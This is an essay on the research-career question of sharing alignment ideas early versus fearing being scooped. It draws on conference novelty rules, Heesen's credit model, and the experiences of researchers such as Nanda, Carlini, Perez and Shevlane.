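# Sharing alignment research ideas early and the fear of being scooped

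## What scooping is and how alignment researchers publish

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence act in accordance with human values and intentions. The field has grown quickly, and people entering it soon have to decide whether to tell others about a research idea before the work is done. Some experienced researchers, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, advise newcomers to share ideas early. Those who hesitate fear that somebody else will then publish first.

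One research team scoops another when it makes the same result, or a very similar one, public before the other does. The slower team loses priority, the credit a research community gives to whoever made a finding public first, even though its work may be just as correct and careful. Economists have measured how much being scooped hurts researchers in one field, and the harm is smaller there than scientists tend to guess.

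### Why priority matters

A scientist who publishes a discovery cannot charge for it or stop anyone from using it. The sociologist Robert K. Merton concluded in 1957 that a scientist's only property in a result is "the recognition by others of the scientist's distinctive part" in producing it. The economist Stein (2024), in *Incentives in Science*, gives that sentence a prominent place in her account of why people do basic research. Profit can motivate work on a new drug, but credit has to provide much of the motivation for work with no obvious buyer. People therefore fight over credit, as Newton and Leibniz did over calculus. Similarly, anyone may build on an alignment result posted online, and its author keeps the credit.

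The fear of being scooped is older than the current rush into AI. In *Behavior Patterns of Scientists*, Merton (1968) made fun of the idea that only "our highly competitive age" had produced scientists who wanted to "scoop" their colleagues, and classed it as mythology.

### Three events that go by one name

People use the word for three quite different events.

One kind of scooping is taking, in which somebody hears an idea in conversation or reads it in a draft, then carries out the project without the person who thought of it. Of the three kinds, only this one requires the idea to have leaked. Conference rules forbid some of it. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, forbids reviewers to use ideas, code or results from a submission until the work is public and the author has given permission. ICML (2026), another large conference, has a similar ban, which lapses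 once the work is public. Neither ban covers ideas heard in conversation. NeurIPS also requires authors to cite any paper that influenced them, but that rule doesn't cover remarks, which are protected mostly by other people's decency and concern for their reputations.

A second kind of scooping is independent discovery, where a team finishes first without having heard of the other team's work. Merton thought independent discovery was normal in science. Stein notes that Merton assembled 264 cases of multiple discovery, and *Classics in Historiography of Science* reproduces his 1961 claim that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that look like the work of one person. If he was even half right, secrecy gives little protection, because rivals can make the same discovery without knowing about the team's work.

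Stein and her co-author Hill needed a strict definition of scooping to study it. They used the Protein Data Bank, an archive where biologists deposit the structure of a protein in confidence some months before their article appears. Two teams count as racing if they worked on an identical protein and both deposited their structures before either became public. The team whose structure comes out second counts as scooped. In one of their examples, a team at the US National Institutes of Health deposited its structure of a protein called Toll-like receptor 3 on 27 June 2005, and a rival structure from the Scripps Research Institute became public on 28 June. If that deposit had been made one or two days later, the pair would not have counted as a race.

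Pairs that miss the line belong to a third kind of event, in which somebody publishes before the other researcher has properly begun. For example, a student with a page of notes searches the literature and finds a paper from last month. That is disappointing, but the student has lost only a plan and perhaps a week. Hill and Stein leave such pairs out of their sample, and by the definition above this is not really scooping, since there was no second result to beat. Newcomers probably encounter this kind most often, because they have more ideas than finished work.

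All three can look alike to the researcher who was scooped. If a researcher mentions an idea at a workshop in March and a preprint with the same idea appears in June, theft can seem the obvious explanation even though work on the preprint may have begun in January. Researchers can't see much of the competing work under way at any moment. In the protein archive, teams deposit a structure only after solving it, and the median gap between deposit and release is about five months.

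### Stages of sharing

Sharing early means telling others about an idea, plan or partial result before the work is ready to publish. This can be anything from a private conversation to a public web page.

A mentor usually hears the most half-formed version of an idea, including the hunches and doubts. But a mentor is only one person, and normally gains if the project goes well. The conversation leaves little record except perhaps some messages. Collaborators see more because they have the code and raw results, and their shared documents and version histories automatically record dates. Those records are private, so they help only if someone asks to see them in a dispute.

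Researchers next talk to others working on the same problem, at a workshop or in a shared office. These listeners typically learn the question and the rough approach, and sometimes an early result. This stage is awkward because they are the best equipped to finish the project themselves, and there is no public record of the conversation.

A public forum post shows everyone as much of an idea as its author chooses to write, and it carries a date that anyone can check. Whether that date secures priority depends on who is judging, because alignment researchers read the field's forums but an academic reviewer may never have opened them. The NeurIPS rules on timing concern "papers" and leave hard questions about publication dates to the area chair, the senior reviewer who handles a submission.

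A preprint is a paper posted publicly, usually on the arXiv repository, before or without peer review. It reveals the method and the results, but by then a rival can take little except the follow-up work. It is also the record that academics recognise most readily. NeurIPS permits preprints partly so that authors can have "the date-stamp". Submitting to a conference can have a similar effect. ICLR, another big machine-learning conference, makes every paper submitted for its 2027 meeting public under its authors' names after the decisions (ICLR, 2026). This includes rejected and withdrawn papers, so even a rejected submission leaves a dated claim to the work.

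### Novelty and near-ties in academic machine learning

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, where reviewers expect a paper to add something that nobody has already published. ICML reviewers score originality from 1 to 4, alongside soundness, presentation and significance, and the review form lists "well-known results" as an example of a reason for the lowest overall recommendation.

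Under the NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines, a paper can count as original if it offers new insight into existing methods or a well-argued combination of known techniques, even without an entirely new method. A theory paper can qualify with a new proof technique. So a team that comes second can still have a publishable paper if it explains why an effect occurs and the first team only reported it. This is harder for papers submitted under "Concept & Feasibility" (a bold idea with early evidence) or "Negative Results", because NeurIPS sets a high bar for originality in both.

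Conferences also tell reviewers not to count concurrent work against a submission's novelty. Concurrent work is similar work that another team did independently at about the same time. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR (2025, in its reviewer guide for the 2026 meeting) all now set the limit at about two months.

| Conference | Full-paper deadline | Rival work is concurrent if it appeared | Rival work that exists only as a preprint |
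|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | 6 May 2026 | after 1 March 2026 | Same rule as for published papers |
| ICML 2026 | 28 January 2026 | less than two months before the deadline | Outside the window, judgment and the custom of the subfield decide |
| ICLR 2026 | 24 September 2025 | on or after 24 July 2025 | Authors need not compare, whatever its age |

The last column matters most for alignment, where much of the work is only ever released as a preprint. Suppose a rival's preprint appears three months before the deadline. NeurIPS treats it as prior work, so the submission has to show what it adds. At ICLR, authors should cite the preprint if they know of it, but reviewers must not reject a paper for lacking the comparison. At ICML, whether the preprint counts as prior work depends on the custom of the subfield, and reviewers can ask the area chair to help them judge.

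The windows used to be longer. ICML's was four months in 2025, so the same three-month-old preprint would have counted as concurrent. ICLR also stated four months for its 2025 meeting, though its example, from 1 July to 1 October, covers three.

The two-month rule protects people who had nearly finished when the rival paper came out, and does little for a team halfway through a six-month project. It may save the submission, but the other team still has the earlier date. NeurIPS authors must still cite and discuss concurrent work and compare results where feasible, and very similar papers get extra scrutiny for plagiarism and missing credit.

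Sharing an idea early does not make the author's own later paper less novel. NeurIPS accepts work that has already appeared as a preprint or at a workshop without formal proceedings, though it warns against "aggressive advertising" of a paper under review. Splitting a project into several papers to claim priority sooner is riskier, because ICML (2026) treats all of an author's submissions to the conference as prior work for one another, to discourage what it calls "thinly sliced contributions".

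### How alignment differs

Alignment research developed largely outside this system. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces the modern field to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago, and reports that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as fringe. Alignment researchers built their own places to publish. The main one is LessWrong, a community forum where posts can get detailed comments within days. Its offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, is more selective. A job in the field is not enough to join, and a writer has to earn the trust of existing members, for example by posting good alignment work on LessWrong. A newcomer will therefore usually make a dated public claim to an idea first on LessWrong or in a preprint.

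Many safety researchers never go on to submit their work for peer review, and the reason they give most readily is that it is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety lab Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". His figure is about right, and if anything too low. ICML took submissions on 28 January 2026 and announced decisions on 30 April. ICLR's current round runs from 16 September to 9 December. The call for papers from NeurIPS (2026) scheduled decisions four and a half months after the deadline. An author who misses a deadline has to wait for another conference.

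Some researchers also avoid the usual venues for reasons other than speed. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, described the reasons that researchers outside academia had given him. They already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were busy and nobody wanted to write them. The first reason does not apply to newcomers, who are outside that circle. Peer review is also less useful for getting noticed than it once was. Adam Gleave, the founder of the safety organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that by the time a big paper reaches a conference, people have usually seen it on Twitter. Academics in machine learning post preprints for similar reasons, and to reduce the risk of being scooped.

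Skipping peer review can also weaken a claim to priority. Researchers in natural language processing, an older academic field that also studies language models, complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream venues and "rediscover" existing methods. Someone worried about being scooped by a rival on the forum may find that the idea was published years ago. A forum post also secures credit mainly among people who read the forum.

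Some competitors don't publish their work. Transformer reports that around 2022, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began tightening control over what their staff could publish. A company may therefore already have a finding that a literature search won't turn up. Priority goes to whoever makes the finding public, so an outsider can still get the credit.

Mentoring programmes do some of what university departments do in other fields. In MATS, the best known, newcomers spend several months doing alignment research under an experienced researcher, so they share their ideas with a mentor from the start. Applications rose roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and the admission rate is now close to Harvard's.

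That growth affects how likely two people are to be working on the same thing. About 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from roughly 300 in 2022, with another 500 or so in policy, governance and other non-technical work. These are rough estimates built from lists of organisations, and they probably miss many independent researchers. A reply to a reader's question under *Estimating the current and future number of AI safety researchers* cites an analysis in which new Alignment Forum posts and preprints rose from under 20 a year in 2017 to over 400 in 2022, with forum posts growing much faster. For interpretability alone, Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours in 2025, described growth from "a handful" of people five years earlier to "potentially hundreds".

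Wiblin, the host, gave his estimate in passing, but its order of magnitude is believable. When only a handful of people worked on interpretability, a researcher could find out who was doing what by asking them all. A few hundred is still small for a scientific field, and specialists on one narrow question may well know each other. But it is too many for anyone to keep track of every unfinished project, especially when a large share of the newcomers learned from the same tutorials and picked their first problems from the same reading.

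## The case for sharing ideas early

Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. He has mentored about 50 junior researchers, and his advice to newcomers is mostly about how they benefit from showing other people their work. He tells them that public research is their best credential because it proves they can finish a project, whether they did it on a famous PhD programme or alone. He also encourages them to release their code, since a result looks better when other people build on it. Anyone who finds publishing intimidating can start with a private document for friends or collaborators.

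Nanda wants newcomers to show people rougher material too. He suggests writing down at least twenty project ideas, privately scoring each out of ten, asking a mentor or collaborators to score the same list, and finding out why any scores differ a lot. For papers, *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (Nanda, 2025) recommends getting feedback at every step, beginning with a bullet-point list of claims, which Nanda finds much easier to comment on than eight dense pages. Authors without a mentor can swap drafts with someone else writing a paper.

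People who want Nanda as their MATS mentor have little choice but to share their work early. In his 2025 application round, he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours on a research problem of their choice and send him what they had learned. They were showing unfinished work to someone whose team could easily finish it. In an earlier round, Nanda helped eight to ten applicants who didn't get a final place write papers based on their trial projects.

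These are good reasons to share, but they don't show that scooping is rare. Other researchers have argued that point more directly.

### Why a listener is unlikely to take the idea

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher known for breaking the defences of machine-learning models, thinks that people who keep their ideas to themselves are worrying about the wrong thing. In *How to win a best paper award* (2026), he argues that ideas are easy to come by and that the hard part is execution, meaning all the work of turning an idea into a convincing, written-up result. Most researchers already have far more ideas than time, so a listener would have to drop a project of their own to take up somebody else's. They would also start behind, because the person with the idea has been thinking about it for longer. Carlini expects the copy to be worse as well as later, and he says he shares his own ideas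 freely.

The most convincing argument for sharing early is that other researchers have little time to take up someone else's idea. Carlini starts roughly five papers for each one he finishes, and he thought all of them were good ideas when he started. A researcher with that many ideas of his own has little reason to pursue a stranger's.

The head start is less reliable because it depends on who hears the idea. A student who has thought about a question for three weeks is not far ahead of a team that already has the code and computing power to answer it.

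Good research ideas do have value. Toby Shevlane, in *How to succeed as an early stage researcher*, notes that senior researchers are reluctant to give their best ideas to a beginner who may execute them poorly, and Nanda regards coming up with good ideas as the hardest research skill to learn. But Shevlane, who was finishing a PhD in AI governance, also estimates that 80 to 100% of the ideas people have early in a research career are bad. If he is right, a newcomer's typical idea is not worth stealing. The occasional good one may be, but the newcomer usually can't tell which one that is without asking someone.

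Execution counts for a lot when safety researchers choose collaborators. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Ethan Perez (2024) gives roughly 70% of the weight to getting ideas to work quickly, which is mostly speed of implementation, and 10% to choosing the high-level direction of the research. Perez often sets the direction himself when he works with junior people, so these weights partly reflect what he needs from them. Still, a mentor like Perez gives little weight to the ideas a newcomer might be guarding.

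One of Nanda's own papers shows how execution can decide who gets the credit. He and his co-authors found that a single direction in a language model's internal activity controls whether the model refuses a request. Other researchers had already tried something similar with less compelling results, so Nanda's team had to justify its version by citing much larger effects, tests on more models and practical uses. This is encouraging for anyone who comes second with a stronger paper, but less so for a newcomer who has the idea first and carries it out weakly.

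### Counting a contribution in months

Elsewhere in the same essay, Carlini makes a point that is in some tension with his advice to share. He believes that within a few years someone else would have found almost anything a given researcher finds, so he measures a contribution by how many months sooner it was published than the next person would have published it. He adds that six months can matter a great deal in a young field, because people settle early on how to do things.

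If a researcher's contribution is measured by how many months they finish ahead of the next team, sharing an idea can reduce it. Suppose a researcher who keeps quiet would finish in month 8 and the next team in month 14, a contribution of six months. If talking to that team saves the researcher two months and the team three, they finish in months 6 and 11, and the contribution falls to five. By this measure, sharing increases the contribution only when it saves the researcher more time than it saves the other team.

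The result in this example still reaches everyone two months sooner. A researcher who mainly wants AI to be safe should be glad of the trade, even though they lose some personal credit.

Carlini can be relaxed about sharing ideas because of the projects he chooses. He advises people to look for work that only they can do, and his own examples combine distant fields. For instance, he noticed that copying a neural network by querying it resembles a problem in cryptanalysis, the study of breaking codes. Few listeners could have acted on that idea, even after hearing all of it. A newcomer who plans to repeat a well-known experiment on a newer model doesn't have this protection, because any competent listener could do it within weeks.

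### Mistaking a neighbour for a rival

Perez tells junior researchers that they are almost never scooped. He says they tend, as he did when he was younger, to see other people's work as closer to their own than it is. His example is chain of thought, the written reasoning that a language model produces before it answers. Many researchers work on chain of thought, but far fewer study whether it faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer. Someone studying faithfulness may panic at a new paper on chain of thought, then read it and find that it addresses a different question.

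Real scoops are rare, and Perez calls them a win. Somebody else has run the experiments, so the slower researcher can compare the results with their own and move on to a newer question. The two projects will usually differ somewhere. For example, one team may have studied models straight after initial training, while the other studied models also trained on human feedback.

Overlap between projects can be easy to handle. In 2024, three groups produced reviews of mechanistic interpretability at about the same time. One of them, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), addressed the overlap in a few lines, describing the other two as "valuable" and concise technical introductions and itself as the first comprehensive review. But reviews are a mild case, because two surveys of a field can both be useful in a way that two announcements of the same discovery can't.

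Perez's reassurance about being scooped depends partly on how few people work on alignment, and he was writing in early 2024 about experimental research outside interpretability. The reassurance is weaker for popular topics and as the field grows. His claim that being scooped is a win is more convincing about what the field learns than about the researcher's prospects.

### What early criticism saves

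Researchers most often lose months of work to projects that were never going to succeed. Carlini tries to avoid this by starting with the part most likely to fail, and by building a rough prototype before anything polished. Showing the plan to a critic is even quicker, because somebody who knows the area may be able to point out in ten minutes that the experiment can't distinguish between two explanations, or that another team tried it last year.

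A rough calculation shows how much time early criticism might save. Carlini finishes about one project in five, so each finished paper comes with four abandoned ones. Suppose each abandoned project takes a month and early criticism halves that. The saving is two months per finished paper. If losing a race wastes six months, sharing is still worthwhile unless it raises the chance of losing by more than 33 percentage points. Only the one-in-five ratio comes from Carlini, and a researcher who has bad critics or already abandons projects quickly would save less.

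Newcomers probably gain more than this, because a listener can easily correct much of what is wrong with their ideas. According to a commenter on Shevlane's post, the usual faults are that the researcher doesn't know about existing work, has misunderstood what the field is trying to do, or lacks the intuition that comes from running experiments. One conversation can fix the first fault and begin to fix the second. Nanda says repeating existing work is a common mistake in interpretability.

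Shevlane recommends that newcomers write out at least ten project ideas and ask someone senior to pick the best few. People often respond to a single idea with polite interest, which is weak evidence of its quality, but ranking ten forces them to say which are worse. He also advises noticing when a listener becomes absorbed in a puzzle, and rebuilding the project around whatever caught their attention.

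Some newcomers consult even their own mentors too rarely. One of Perez's research fellows, commenting on *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, wrote that Perez's collaborators routinely book too few meetings with him and underrate the value of telling him more. Fear of being scooped is unlikely to explain this, since Perez gains if their projects succeed.

Criticism can also lead people to abandon a good idea. When Shevlane first suggested that AI developers could give people controlled access to a model without releasing it, his colleagues were lukewarm. He wrote the paper anyway, and they became excited once they saw a draft. One commenter argued that the best early-career work in AI safety tends to come from people who follow their own curiosity and ignore authority. He suspected that the foundations of quantum information theory could have been laid much sooner if senior physicists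 hadn't told generations of students that the underlying questions were distasteful.

The commenter who had listed the usual faults disagreed. He believed that more than 95% of students starting AI PhDs at Berkeley, a very selective programme, have bad ideas, and he guessed that most of the best researchers did too when they started. Neither commenter had survey data. A newcomer can still learn from both by separating factual criticism from matters of taste. If a listener says that another team has already run the experiment, the newcomer should check and probably stop. A listener's boredom is weaker evidence against the idea, especially when the idea is still badly explained.

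### How talking brings collaborators

Carlini's award-winning EuroCrypt paper began with a question he asked after a talk. The cryptographer Adi Shamir had presented work extending one of Carlini's earlier papers, and Carlini asked whether it could go further in a particular direction. Shamir found the question interesting but didn't know how to do it. Carlini spent the next 12 hours on a partial solution and emailed it to him. Shamir had ideas about how to continue, and the two of them wrote the paper with three others.

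In another case, Anish Athalye emailed Carlini in 2017 and asked him to try to break a paper that Athalye was preparing for a conference. Carlini was one of the people most able to break it, and he did. They realised that the attack would work on other papers too, and used it to break others at the same conference. The claims in Athalye's draft didn't survive, but sharing it led him to publish a different paper with Carlini on the attacks.

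Both emails contained work as well as an idea. Carlini says the chance of a reply rises sharply with the time the sender has put in, and suggests telling the recipient which steps are done and where their help would matter. Sharing partial work also reduces the risk of being scooped, because it shows that the sender is ahead and makes collaborating more attractive than competing.

Even a brief remark can draw useful feedback. Shevlane had noticed AI researchers borrowing an argument from computer security, where people often say that publicising a flaw helps everyone to fix it. He doubted that the misuse of AI would be as easy to patch, and said so during a round of updates at a meeting. A colleague told him the point was original. Allan Dafoe, a senior researcher in AI governance, was enthusiastic and became his co-author, and a phrase that Dafoe liked in the draft became the title. Shevlane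 calls it his most successful paper. If he had waited until the idea was ready before sharing it, he might never have learned that it was his best.

Nanda describes the general principle as increasing one's "luck surface area". He told 80,000 Hours that people should get to know others and sometimes say yes, so that opportunities come their way. He receives more emails than he can answer, and a good research idea is one of the things that makes him reply. If somebody asks whether a particular extension of a paper is worth doing, and it is, he is willing to teach them when he has time. A newcomer without credentials can therefore use an idea as evidence of ability, but only by sharing it. Nanda recommends writing to a paper's first author, who is usually more junior and has more time than the famous names at the end of the author list.

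These success stories come from people whose careers went well. Someone who shared an idea and never heard back is less likely to write an essay about it, so the stories show how collaborations start but not how often an email leads to one.

### The list of 200 open problems

Researchers can also share plans so that two people don't unknowingly do the same work. Perez thinks that at the start of a project, talking to people is often better than reading papers, partly because people know what others are working on now. Nanda took a more public approach in 2022 by posting a list of 200 open problems in mechanistic interpretability for anyone to work on.

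Nanda sorted the problems into nine areas and graded them by difficulty. Those marked A might take a beginner between a few days and two weeks, while those marked C could occupy an intern for two or three months. One problem was to work out how a very small language model adds five-digit numbers. Nanda wanted newcomers to know where to start. He was giving away far more projects than he could ever have done himself, so Carlini's claim that researchers have more ideas than time was true of him.

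A public list can also lead to duplicated work, because it sends many beginners to the same questions. Jay Bailey, a reader who had been working through the list, put all the problems into one spreadsheet, mainly so that people could scan them and sort them by difficulty, but also to help people avoid duplicating work and find collaborators. Anyone who was working on a problem and wanted help, or who knew that somebody had already done it, could leave a comment for him to add. Nanda pointed readers to the spreadsheet and said they could leave their contact details there.

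If two people want to work on the same problem, the register lets the second see the first one's name and offer to help or choose something else. Adding an entry takes almost no effort and reveals little, since the problem is already public. But the register depends on people keeping it up to date. Someone who gives up after a week may leave their name there for a year and put others off, and a researcher who never checks it can still duplicate the work. It also suits problems that somebody has already listed better than original ideas, which an entry would give away.

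In July 2024 Nanda added a note to the list saying it was fairly out of date and that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems worth working on. His main example of a missing topic was sparse autoencoders, which he then considered one of the more interesting areas in the field.

### Sparse autoencoders

The history of sparse autoencoders is a harder test of sharing early, because a well-funded company published something similar soon afterwards. A language model seems to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap, which researchers call superposition. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network with one hidden layer, to interpret the overlapping activity, as Nanda (2024) explains in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*.

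Lee Sharkey and colleagues posted an interim report on the method in December 2022. A fuller paper by Hoagy Cunningham, Sharkey and others followed in September 2023. Anthropic published a similar paper a few weeks later.

The early report gave rivals about nine months to overtake Sharkey, but the paper he co-authored still came out before Anthropic's. The report also made his claim to the idea much clearer, because it was a dated public record from about ten months before Anthropic's paper. If he had waited for the full paper, he would have been only weeks ahead, close enough that reviewers would treat the two 2023 papers as concurrent under the two-month rule that the large conferences now use.

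The dates don't show whether the report helped Anthropic move faster. Anthropic's researchers had published their own work on superposition in 2022, so they had good reason to look for a tool like this anyway. The dates also don't show who got more attention, though a company with a large audience has an obvious advantage.

Sharkey remained prominent in the field and on working terms with Anthropic's researchers. He is the first author of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a newer list of research questions whose co-authors include Nanda and three people from Anthropic. Researchers from organisations that might have kept their plans from one another jointly published what they thought needed doing.

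By September 2025, Nanda was describing sparse autoencoders as useful but less promising than he had once hoped, and the area as oversubscribed. Sharkey had shared his early results before the area became crowded. A newcomer with a sparse autoencoder project in 2025 had many more potential rivals, and so needed a better reason to think that nobody else was already doing it.

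## Why credit and careers give reasons for caution

In 1610 Galileo saw Saturn's rings and thought he had discovered that the planet was a triple star. He announced the discovery as an anagram so that he could later prove when he had made it without helping his rivals. The philosopher Remco Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, uses the story to show that scientists cared about priority before they routinely published their work openly, which began around 1665 with the first journals. A newcomer who explains an idea over lunch has neither of Galileo's protections, because the listener learns the whole idea and nobody can later prove when the newcomer had it.

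### Credit for an idea told in conversation

If a similar paper appears some months after the lunch, the newcomer can't show that they had the idea first. They are worse off if the listener belongs to a well-known team, because more people will read that team's paper and cite it. A newcomer who complains is asking strangers to believe them over an established researcher, who may also be a future employer.

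Emailing the listener a short summary after the conversation creates a dated but private record. Publishing a small result protects the researcher much better, and Heesen argues that even a researcher who cares only about credit should often want to do it.

Heesen was answering fellow philosopher Michael Strevens, who thinks competition for priority gives scientists a reason to hide everything until they have made a discovery. In Strevens's account, scientists would all gain if everyone shared, but each does better by keeping quiet, so sharing depends on a kind of social contract. Heesen replies that researchers can often split a large discovery into smaller publishable results and claim credit for each as they go.

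### Heesen's model of a research race

In Heesen's model, two or more researchers race through the same project, completing several stages in order. How long each stage takes depends partly on luck, though faster researchers are more likely to finish first. Whoever finishes a stage can publish the result or keep it secret. Publishing earns credit for that stage and any earlier unpublished ones, but it also lets every rival start on the next stage. A researcher who keeps the result secret can work on the next stage alone, but gets no credit for the finished stage if a rival completes and publishes it first.

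Suppose two equally fast researchers compete on a project with two stages, each worth 16 units of credit, and one of them has just finished the first stage. If she publishes, she gets 16 units immediately and has an even chance of winning the other 16, so she can expect 24 in total.

If she keeps quiet and the second stage is as hard as the first, she has an even chance of finishing the project before her rival catches up, which would earn her all 32 units. If the rival catches up first, the rival publishes the first stage, and she has an even chance of winning the remaining 16. Her expected total from keeping quiet is 20, so she should publish.

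A researcher who is ahead can expect more credit from secrecy when the second stage is quick. In one of Heesen's examples, the second stage takes a third as long as the first, on average, but earns the same credit. The leader then has a 75% chance of finishing it before her rival catches up, and her expected total credit from keeping quiet rises to 26.

| What the leader does with the first stage | Expected credit if both stages are equally hard | Expected credit if the second stage is three times as quick |
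|---|---|---|
| Publishes it | 24 | 24 |
| Keeps it secret | 20 | 26 |

These figures assume that the rival publishes whatever they finish. Heesen proves a more general result. Suppose that, for every researcher, the credit for a stage multiplied by the speed at which they complete it is at least as large for every earlier stage as for every later one. Then publishing each stage immediately is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern of behaviour in which nobody could gain by acting differently alone. This condition requires the community to credit partial results at least in proportion to their difficulty. Researchers who finish the last step often get a disproportionate share of the credit, and Heesen accepts that this may explain why some scientists keep their partial results to themselves.

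Another of his examples should reassure newcomers. One researcher is three times as fast as the other, and the two stages are equally hard. If both publish everything, the slower one can expect 8 of the 32 units. If only the slower one switches to secrecy, that share falls to 5.75, and the faster one gains the difference. The faster researcher would lose only 0.75 out of 24 by making the same switch. The slower researcher loses more from secrecy because a slow researcher rarely keeps a lead long enough to reach the next stage.

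Someone who publishes an idea early can still lose the larger achievement to a competitor. Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes got credit for publishing the theory behind the laser, but they lost the race to build one, partly because their paper had prompted other teams to try.

The model is less helpful for ideas shared over lunch, because Heesen considers only results that are good enough to publish, an objection Strevens raised. Heesen answers that scientists share much less of their unpublishable material, and that a community that wants them to share it should give them credit for doing so. Alignment researchers partly do this already, since a forum post can earn its author recognition, as Sharkey's interim report on sparse autoencoders did. A newcomer with a good idea therefore has a reason to turn it quickly into a small result with a date on it.

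Heesen also assumes that a stage earns the same credit no matter who completes it, so his model doesn't address the worry about famous teams. On the other hand, he leaves out the benefits of feedback and assumes that somebody always finishes the project. Strevens allows for projects that fail, which Heesen admits is more realistic. If sharing raises the chance that anyone succeeds, researchers have more reason to share than Heesen's figures suggest.

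### When a newcomer has only one project

The people who advise newcomers to share early usually have less to lose from being scooped. Nanda has supervised more than 20 papers, so if another team publishes one of his results first, he has plenty of others. A newcomer may have spent six months on the only project they can show an employer. If they abandon it after being scooped, the employer may not be able to distinguish them from an applicant who gave up.

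Established researchers also hear more ideas when newcomers follow their advice to share early, so they benefit even if the newcomers don't. The advice may still be right, but this is a reason to ask what happens when people with less to fall back on follow it.

Anaeli V. is one such person. On 23 February 2026 she posted *So You Want to Contribute to AI Governance Research* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that many people in AI safety use. She wrote that she had a background in policy and that her contract job was ending. She had heard that people who want to enter the field should stop applying for jobs and start doing useful work. She contacted researchers, found a question about AI and biosecurity on a list, and began scoping the project and surveying the relevant regulation. By the time she had a full plan, she had learned that someone at an organisation linked to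 effective altruism was already working on nearly the same topic. She decided that she had nothing distinct to add.

She had been talking to several experts throughout, but none of them knew about the other work because it wasn't public. Her case counts against the claim that talking to people early will reveal who else is working on a question. She lost time because another researcher had kept their project private, not because anyone stole her idea. A one-line public notice from that researcher could have saved her weeks of work.

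Aaron Scher, who was reading applications for AI governance research jobs, replied on 25 February. One of the main things he looks for is a record of successful, relevant work. He said he wouldn't mark an applicant's work down much if something similar came out at the same time, as long as the work contained new contributions and showed no sign of plagiarism. He also thought it was often useful for several teams to attempt the same question independently, since they notice different things.

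This should reassure people who have finished something, but Anaeli V. pointed out the next day that she had done only preparatory work. She also said that fellowships ask applicants for previous research before giving them the mentoring they need to produce it. Scher's view matters because he was making hiring decisions, but he is only one reviewer, and employers in technical alignment may care more about being first.

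On 4 March he added that very careless work might not help an application, but that even unoriginal work probably would, provided the applicant was honest about what was new. He considers good single-author work an especially strong signal. By this standard, a newcomer who is well into a project when a rival publishes should usually finish it.

Scher also tentatively suggested that people can share too early. When junior people ask him about a project idea, they have usually spent less than half an hour on it, and the idea is too vague for him to judge. He would rather they first spent a couple of hours reading the relevant literature, writing a detailed plan and testing the riskiest part. If another team turns out to be ahead, they will have lost little time.

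Anaeli V. proposed that anyone who takes a project from a public list should leave a dated comment, so that later readers can ask whether the work continues. Another commenter suggested treating a project as abandoned unless the person posts a short update every three weeks. This would help keep a register like the one for Nanda's 200 problems up to date.

### What reviewers count as new

A researcher who finishes second has, in effect, replicated the first researcher's result. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda counts careful replications of shaky findings as novel, along with negative results and failed replications of popular papers, because they change what people ought to believe. But he says many reviewers and researchers act as though they disagree.

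He prefers to do whatever research has the most scientific value and adapt it for peer review afterwards, but he admits that he is "in a fortunate position" to be able to do this and that there are "real career incentives around getting published". A PhD student who needs conference papers to graduate has to consider what reviewers want from the start.

Careful researchers can suffer most from this. Nanda complains that the emphasis on novelty encourages ambitious, shaky claims over simple, rigorous ones. Once someone has published a weak case for a claim, proving it properly seems less exciting, even though it may be more useful. A hasty rival can therefore take much of the credit for a claim that a slower team was about to establish. The slower team can protect itself by posting its own early evidence, clearly labelled as preliminary.

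Nanda doesn't welcome every repeat of earlier work. He isn't interested in papers that apply a method in a standard setting where he already expected it to work, because he learns little from them. A newcomer with such a project will get little sympathy from him or from reviewers if another team publishes first.

A slower team might present its work as Nanda did in one of his own papers. Earlier researchers had found that an AI model that played the board game Othello kept track of the board. They used a non-linear probe, a fairly complicated tool for reading information out of a model's internal activity. Nanda found the same information with a simpler linear probe, which was evidence that the model represents it in a simpler way. He claimed credit for that difference and was careful not to claim the original discovery. He was building on published work, so he hadn't lost a race, but a scooped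 team can do the same if its project differs from the winner's in some way that matters. A newcomer may need a mentor to tell them which differences matter.

### When AI agents do the engineering

Carlini's argument that ideas are safe to share depends on execution being slow, since a listener has to drop other work and catch up. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, have weakened that argument. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task they can complete, based on the time human testers took. In METR's original results, that length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are still improving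 rapidly and are becoming harder to measure.

The models are good at coding, which makes up much of the work in a newcomer's experiments. AI also speeds up research inside the companies. METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's view that most of the increase probably came from AI doing AI research. A head start of a few weeks never gave much protection against a company research team, and it now gives even less.

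Models are worse at judging which experiments are worth running than at running them. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. It is therefore easier to get experiments run than to find good ones, which makes a good idea more valuable to a listener than it used to be.

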